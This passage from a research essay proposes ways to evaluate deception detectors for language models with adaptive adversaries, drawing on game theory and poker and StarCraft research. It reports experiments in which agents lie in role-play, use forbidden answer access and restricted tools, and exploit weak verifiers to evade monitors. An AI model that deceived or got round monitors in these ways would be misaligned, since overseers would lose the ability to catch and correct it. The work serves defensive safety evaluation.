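The monitor can't affect R, so it minimises the agent's payoff by making V as large as possible. The agent looks for the behaviour with the highest payoff against the monitor's best response, as player 1 does in the definition of the game value. In training, the researchers count only positive scores against the agent, so it gains nothing when the monitor makes a mistake. If task rewards lie between 0 and 1 and λ is 1.5, an agent that succeeds by deception and receives the full penalty gets −0.5, less than it would get for failing honestly.

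Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, the agent is honest in every equilibrium and the monitor's reports are correct. The result still holds if the verifier makes small errors. Suppose a correct report should score at least c more than an incorrect one, and no score is wrong by more than ε on average. At worst, the correct report loses ε and the incorrect one gains ε, which leaves a margin of at least c − 2ε, so correct reports still score higher on average if ε is less than c/2. The penalty must also remain large enough to outweigh the gains from deception.

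They then estimate ε from their verifier's error rates. The main verifier, Qwen3-8B, rejected 8.8% of correct accusations. Each such error turns +c into −c, a difference of 2c, so the average error is about 0.18c, well below the limit. But the theorem requires a limit on the worst-case error, not the average. If the verifier always rejected correct accusations about one rare kind of deception, the error there would be 2c, and a learning agent would have a strong incentive to deceive in that way.

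The researchers start with agents already trained to deceive. They update the monitor several times while the agent stays fixed, then update the agent once, and repeat. In one test, they ask an agent in a professional role about a mistake or hidden motive. In another, the agent searches the web with access to correct answers it is forbidden to use. In the third, it has access to restricted tools in a simulated shop. The table compares the full method with a version in which the monitor doesn't learn.

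| Agent | Monitor | Deceptive answers in role-play | Searches using forbidden access | Shopping tasks completed without restricted tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Fixed | 60.4% | 48.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Learning | 6.3% | 0% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Fixed | 22.4% | 97.3% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Learning | 9.4% | 0% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fixed | 96.6% | 24.8% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Learning | 7.2% | 0% | 85.9% |

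Letting the monitor learn helped in every comparison. The search results are the most convincing because it takes no interpretation to tell whether the agent used the forbidden access. The role-play figures rely on judgments by GPT-5.6 Sol, which agreed with human judges on 93.3% of 480 samples. These figures have wide margins of uncertainty, and for Qwen3-4B the reported margins of 29 and 19 points are larger than the gap between the two results. The monitor didn't need to be as capable as the agent. With Qwen3-8B, a 3-billion-parameter monitor was about as effective as one the same size as the agent.

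The verifier is the weak point because it stays fixed while the agent and the monitor adapt to it. Li and colleagues make verification easier by requiring each accusation to quote the behaviour and the evidence for it. A simple program rejects quotations that don't appear in the record, so the verifier judges only whether the quotations support the accusation. Without the program's check, the verifier approved about half of the false accusations, and the agent used the forbidden access in 99.9% of searches despite the learning monitor. The agent did the same when the verifier had to score accusations without reasoning first, which made it reject 87% of the correct ones.

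These results also provide little evidence about deceptive capability, because the agents had a strong incentive to stop deceiving and mostly did. An agent that could still deceive but had no reason to would produce the same figures.

### How far each side adapted

| Study | Who learns | Amount of adaptation | What the learners have access to | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saad and colleagues | Detector | 225 games | Dialogue, votes, results and true roles | New scripts from the same source, and human games |
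| Sarkar and colleagues | Both, except one crewmate | Several alternating rounds | Games against frozen opponents; crewmates also learn from the impostor's true identity | Impostors trained to beat the crewmates |
| Ying and colleagues | Deceiver | One revision | Record and outcome of a bidding session | New contracts, same client |
| Pfründer and colleagues | Deceiver | Up to ten tries per story | Verdict and confidence after each try | Same classifier |
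| Li and colleagues | Both, except the verifier | Alternating updates throughout training | Monitor: full record and verifier's scores; agent: rewards and penalties | The trained agent's own behaviour |

Only two of the five studies let both sides learn, so the learners in the other three never faced an opponent that adapted to them. Ying and colleagues' bidders might have lost their advantage if the client had learned even once, and a detector with a new threshold might have caught Llama's rewritten lies.

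*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) applies the same design to a neighbouring problem, training a generator of false statements and a detector of them over several rounds. The detector's feedback trains the generator, whose output becomes labelled training data for the detector. After an update, the generator's new errors soon stopped improving the detector much, so training continues for further rounds. A deception detector could run out of useful examples in the same way, although hallucination isn't deception.

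Tests against opponents from outside the training process are even rarer than tests against opponents that learn. Saad and colleagues tested their detector on human players, who had no part in its training, but those players weren't trying to beat it. Sarkar and colleagues' impostors were trying to beat the crewmates, but they came from the same training process. The KataGo researchers went further. After nine rounds of attack and defence, they introduced a new adversary that had played no part in those rounds. None of these five studies reports a comparable test, in which a separately developed deceiver trains against the finished detector or a separately developed detector trains against the finished deceiver.

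## Building an evaluation with adaptive detectors

Testing against separately developed opponents is one step in a longer procedure. Most of the steps come from game research, and a few are inferences from what went wrong in the studies described so far. None of those studies carried out all of the steps on a language model.

### Setting up the test

The evaluator first defines the task and the payoffs, including what the deceiver must make the listener believe and what counts as success. Success should require that the listener is misled. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect score by giving up on the deception.

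To check whether a task produces planned deception or a reflex, Smith and colleagues suggest telling the model that its listener already knows the truth and seeing whether it still lies. If it does, the lie is probably a reflex. Similarly, a dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then go and play in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned a habit.

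The payoffs also determine the false-positive rate. If a company's model handles 100,000 sessions a day, nearly all of them honest, and its staff can review 1,000 alarms a day, the detector can flag about 1% of sessions. The evaluator should set the threshold for that rate using many honest transcripts that are kept out of the test. With only 1,000, the threshold depends on the ten most suspicious transcripts, and the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%.

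Next, the evaluator chooses the classes of detector, such as language models that read transcripts, classifiers that read activations, or interviewers that question the deceiver. They should include the kind the deceiver would face in use and at least one very different kind, because one detector can miss a weakness that another finds easily.

The evaluator then freezes the deceiver, as Timbers and colleagues do with the players they test. For a language model, this means keeping the weights, instructions and sampling settings constant. If a company hosts the model, the company has to agree not to update it during the test.

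### Raising the detector's budget

The evaluator now trains detectors against the frozen deceiver with increasing adaptation budgets and plots the deceiver's success rate against the budget. The idea comes from Timbers and colleagues' proposal to report how much training an exploiter needed. In their Go experiments, the exploiter found an effective exploit no matter how many simulations the target ran per move, but it took much longer when the target ran more. Applying the idea to deception detectors at a fixed false-positive rate is an inference from that work.

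| Labelled transcripts given to the detector (invented figures) | Success of a deceiver with an obvious tell | Success of a deceiver with a subtle tell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 25% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 22% |

The two deceivers seem equally hard to catch with a fixed detector (first row) and nearly equally hard with a detector given 10,000 transcripts. But a company that expects to collect only a few hundred examples would find one of them much harder to catch.

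At each budget, the evaluator should train several detectors, pick the best on one set of transcripts and score it on another, so a lucky result doesn't lower the curve. Each kind of access, such as text alone or text and activations, needs its own curve. A curve that levels off may mean the detectors have found everything their class can find, or that training got stuck, as it did for some of KataGo's adversaries. Testing whether the detectors find a planted tell helps distinguish the two.

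The last step is to test the finished deceiver against detectors that were kept out of development. A separate team builds these detectors, trains them against the deceiver, and runs them once. Tseng and colleagues' new KataGo adversary is the closest precedent. If the new detectors catch much more than the old ones did at the same budget, the original curve overstated how well the deceiver evades detection.

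To measure a detector, the evaluator reverses the roles, keeping the detector and its threshold fixed while deceivers adapt to it with increasing budgets. The curve then shows the share of deceptions the detector catches at each budget. The evaluator also has to remeasure the false-positive rate on honest transcripts from the adapted models, because their honest behaviour may have changed. Models trained to deceive a monitor should be used only for testing, not deployed.

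### Growing a population

These two measurements each hold one side still. To find out what happens when both sides adapt, researchers grow a population of strategies on each side. The *double oracle* method, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003, does this in three steps:

1. Put every strategy found so far into a table and find the equilibrium of that small game.
2. For each side, find the best response to the other side's equilibrium mix, searching the full game.
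3. Add the new strategies to the table and repeat until neither side can find an improvement.

In the bluffing game, suppose the deceiver starts by always bluffing. The best response is always to call, the best response to that is never to bluff, and the best response to a player who never bluffs is always to fold. A deceiver trained only against this latest detector would go back to always bluffing, and the cycle would repeat forever. Double oracle avoids the cycle by keeping all four strategies. The deceiver's average gains in chips are:

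| | Detector always calls | Detector always folds |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiver always bluffs | 0 | 1 |
| Deceiver never bluffs | 1/2 | 0 |

If the deceiver chooses "always bluff" with probability b, it earns (1 − b)/2 against a detector that calls and b against one that folds. These are equal at b = 1/3. If the detector calls with probability c, a deceiver that always bluffs earns 1 − c and one that never bluffs earns c/2, which are equal at c = 2/3. At these probabilities, the deceiver earns 1/3 whichever strategy either player uses against the other's mix. The two mixes form the equilibrium of the full game, so further best responses gain nothing and the method stops.

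Stopping early would have been a mistake, because the deceiver's exploitability did not fall until the last step. A deceiver who always bluffs is as exploitable as one who never bluffs. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such methods, notes that exploitability can even rise until the final round. Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game, but it may have to add every strategy first, as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

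Exact best responses can't be computed for language models. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) replaced exact best responses with players trained by reinforcement learning, and filled in the payoff table by simulating games. Their method, *policy-space response oracles*, also lets the researcher choose which mix of opponents the new player trains against. Lanctot and colleagues gave every earlier strategy a minimum probability, because a player trained only against the equilibrium mix may never learn to handle strategies the mix leaves out.

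They also measured how badly players can overfit to the opponents they train with. They trained pairs of agents to play laser tag in several runs that differed only in their random seeds. When they paired agents from different runs, the combined score was 34% lower on one map, and 72% lower on a larger one, than for agents that had trained together. With a version of the population method, the drops were 5.5% and 15%. An evaluator could check detectors the same way, by retraining the deceiver with a new seed and seeing whether the detectors still catch it.

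In Leduc poker, population-trained players won more from a fixed set of opponents, but players trained with an older self-play method ended up less exploitable.

### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a population with specialised roles. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, call it a league. It had three kinds of learner:

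- Three *main agents*, one for each of the game's races, trained against themselves and all past players.
- Three *main exploiters* trained only to beat the main agents. They joined the league once they beat all three in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit, and then started again from a network that imitated human players.
- Six *league exploiters* looked for strategies that beat the whole league.

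The main agents met difficult opponents more often. If an agent beats an opponent with probability w, its chance of facing that opponent is proportional to (1 − w)^k, where k sets how strongly the selection favours hard opponents. With k = 2 and three opponents that it beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it would face them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of games. An agent trained on a plain average could ignore a rare but devastating strategy with little loss to that average.

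Vinyals and colleagues tested the design in a smaller setup with one map and one race. Adding main exploiters to a league of main agents raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1540 to 1693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. A measure of the whole population's performance against other populations rose much more, from 6% to 35% and then 62%. This measure is closer to exploitability than Elo is because it lets each side choose its best mix of players.

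A league for deception would have a main detector, deceivers trained only against its current version, and other deceivers trained against every past detector. This design is an inference from AlphaStar's training in StarCraft. The final detector would still need tests from outside the league. Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar's main agents against 17 held-out strategies and found that the agents improved during training. AlphaStar was also rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, but the researchers say the games behind that rating do not directly measure how exploitable it would be if people played it repeatedly.

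### Detectors that can be exploited in turn

AlphaStar's exploiters were fragile. In one part of the league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. A detector tuned to one deceiver is similarly fragile because it becomes less sensitive wherever that deceiver happens to be honest.

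Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured how well a response tailored to one limit hold'em program plays against that program and against others. They typically recorded five million hands played by a program, counted how often it took each action in each kind of situation, and computed a best response to those frequencies in a simplified version of the game. Against a weak program called A60, the tailored response won 2.17 big blinds per hand, while a near-equilibrium player won 0.093. But the response built for A60 lost to all seven other programs, by between 0.305 and 0.701 big blinds per hand. The responses built for six other programs all lost to A60, even though it was weak.

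Their compromise, the *restricted Nash response*, assumes that the opponent follows the recorded habits with probability p and otherwise plays whatever does the most damage. The solution to this modified game is an ordinary best response at p = 1 and an equilibrium strategy at p = 0. The researchers prove that no other strategy with the same or lower exploitability wins more against the recorded habits.

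| Counter-strategy | Result against A60 | Worst result against the seven others |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | −45 |
| Near-equilibrium player | 93 | 0 |

The researchers chose p to hold exploitability to about 100. This reduced the winnings from A60 by nearly three quarters, but they were still six times what the near-equilibrium player won. The reduction was smaller against stronger programs, and against two of them the restricted response won about as much as the best response.

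In poker, a player can become much less exploitable by giving up a little of its gain against the target. The same trade is much less attractive in the bluffing game. A detector that never calls gains the most from a deceiver who never bluffs, but is itself exploitable by 2/3. To halve its exploitability, it has to call one bet in three, which also halves its gain over the game value. Nobody has measured which of these two patterns deception detectors follow.

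If a monitor will face other deceivers, a restricted response is still a better starting point than a best response. How far to trust the recorded habits also depends on how much data there is. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling) addresses cases where information about the opponent is inaccurate or incomplete, as it normally would be for a newly released model.

### Scores as a share of the ceiling

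Two poker programs from 2026 show how well a player can adapt during a match. Both play Leduc poker, where researchers can compute the best-response ceiling, the most any player could win from a given opponent.

*AlphaExploitem* trains a network that reads the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. Its training opponents included eight hand-written players, such as one that raises almost every time. The researchers tested the network on those eight players and on twelve new ones. Each percentage in the table is the average winnings divided by the average ceiling.

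| Average winnings, big blinds per hand | Eight familiar opponents | Twelve new opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Best-response ceiling | 1.53 | 1.92 |
| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 (72%) | 1.16 (60%) |
| AlphaExploitem without the record of earlier hands | 0.54 (35%) | 0.52 (27%) |
| Equilibrium player | 0.41 (27%) | 0.53 (28%) |

The raw winnings support the researchers' conclusion that the program exploits new opponents as effectively as familiar ones. But the new opponents were easier to exploit, so the program took a smaller share of what it could have won. It still did far better than the equilibrium player, and hiding the earlier hands halved its winnings, so adapting accounted for much of its success.

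StratFormer, a program by Caen and colleagues, learns first to predict an opponent's actions and then to exploit them. In training, it imitates the equilibrium strategy more closely when the opponent is harder to exploit. Against twelve held-out opponents, it won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium player did on the same cards. The maximum possible gain averaged 0.46, so it captured about 23% of the possible gain. Nearly two thirds of the total gain came from one very aggressive opponent. Without that opponent, StratFormer captured about 10% of the possible gain.

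StratFormer also lost 0.171 more than the equilibrium player against an opponent that calls slightly too often, apparently because it bluffed too much at someone who rarely folds. A version that learned only from best responses had almost the same average gain as the full program, but lost about twice as much to an equilibrium player (0.101 compared with 0.050). That version had a shorter test, so the comparison is rough.

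AlphaExploitem's 60% and StratFormer's 23% are not directly comparable either. Caen and colleagues made StratFormer's opponents by changing only decisions in which the equilibrium strategy already mixes actions. An equilibrium player gains nothing from such changes, for the same reason that the equilibrium detector earns the same from all three deceivers in the bluffing game. AlphaExploitem's opponents had cruder flaws, and an equilibrium player collects 28% of the ceiling from the new opponents without adapting. If we count only winnings beyond the equilibrium player's, AlphaExploitem captured about 45% of what remained, while StratFormer's figure stays at about 23%.

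Nobody can compute the best possible detection rate for a language model's deception. But an evaluator can build a deceiver with a planted tell, for which the best possible rate is known, and report what share of that rate the adaptive detector reaches. For other models, the evaluator can substitute the rate of the best detector found so far, but the share will then change whenever someone finds a better one.

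### Difficulties and replies

The most obvious difficulty is the amount of compute needed for training. AlphaStar's twelve learners each used 32 of Google's AI chips for 44 days, or nearly 17,000 chip-days. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a similar league that could process training data at only a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. Testing one frozen deceiver takes much less compute than running a league. If the detectors only read transcripts, the evaluator can generate the transcripts once and use them to train every detector. Detectors that interview the deceiver take more compute because each needs new conversations.

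Growing a population takes a lot of computation because new players need training and every new pairing needs games. With ten deceivers and ten detectors, adding one to each side creates 21 new pairings. Researchers are trying to reduce this computation, for example in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026). Most evaluators should probably begin with the two frozen tests and grow a population only if those tests leave an important question unanswered.

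Detectors may also learn quirks of the test. Timbers and colleagues' Go exploiter won because of how their program handled the end of the game. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the program the win, but the computer scored the game with those stones still on the board. A detector may similarly learn to recognise the instructions that produced the lies. Keeping some detectors out of development doesn't solve this, because they can learn the same quirk from the same transcripts. The evaluator also needs new scenarios, and honest and deceptive cases that share the same instructions wherever possible. It would also help to have language models write the detector as code, as they do with game strategies in *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), so that people could see which features it relies on.

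The detector classes may be too narrow to include the one that matters. When the evaluator is measuring a deceiver, this makes the model look more skilled than it is. When the evaluator is measuring a monitor, a narrow class of deceivers makes the monitor look safer than it is, which is the more dangerous error. Testing several classes reduces the problem but can't remove it. Bighashdel and colleagues repeat a suitably modest wording for a Nash equilibrium (NE) found with limited computation, "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE". A safety report could likewise say that no deceiver within a stated budget got past the monitor more than a stated share of the time.

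Companies may replace a model before its evaluation is finished, but the old detectors can still be useful if the new model shares some of its predecessor's habits. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling designed their compromise with this situation in mind and tested it on two closely related poker programs. The best response to the first program won 75 against the second, compared with 106 for a response built for the second. Restricted responses carried over better, with the same comparison giving 105 and 111. They also tested a player that could choose among four restricted responses during 1,000-hand matches, and it beat two unfamiliar programs by more than a near-equilibrium player did. An evaluator could keep a similar set of detectors to try on a new model while training new ones.

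Some worst cases may need a larger budget than any real detector will have. The curve over budget mostly addresses this objection, because readers can look up the result at a realistic budget. But budgets can grow quickly. A company that monitors every session may collect more transcripts in a week than the evaluator ever had, although most will lack reliable labels.

### What to report

Suppose two laboratories each announce that their model deceives an adaptive detector 20% of the time. To compare the figures, a reader needs to know:

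- the task, the payoffs, and how often the model refused or did not try to deceive
- the model's version, instructions and settings
- the false-positive rate, whether it applies to each message or each session, and how many honest cases set the threshold
- the classes of detector, and whether they could read private reasoning or activations, or ask questions
- the whole curve, starting from a fixed detector, with budgets in transcripts, queries and computation
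- the number of training runs at each budget, including failures, and the margin of error
- how well the same detectors found a planted tell
- the results for detectors kept out of development, and what their builders knew about the deceiver
- which side adapted last

Even then, one laboratory may be better at training detectors. The laboratories can check this by running their procedures on the same open model, with fixed weights and instructions. If that model succeeds 30% of the time against the first laboratory's detectors and 10% against the second's, the second laboratory probably has the stronger detectors, which would make its own model's 20% success rate the more impressive result.
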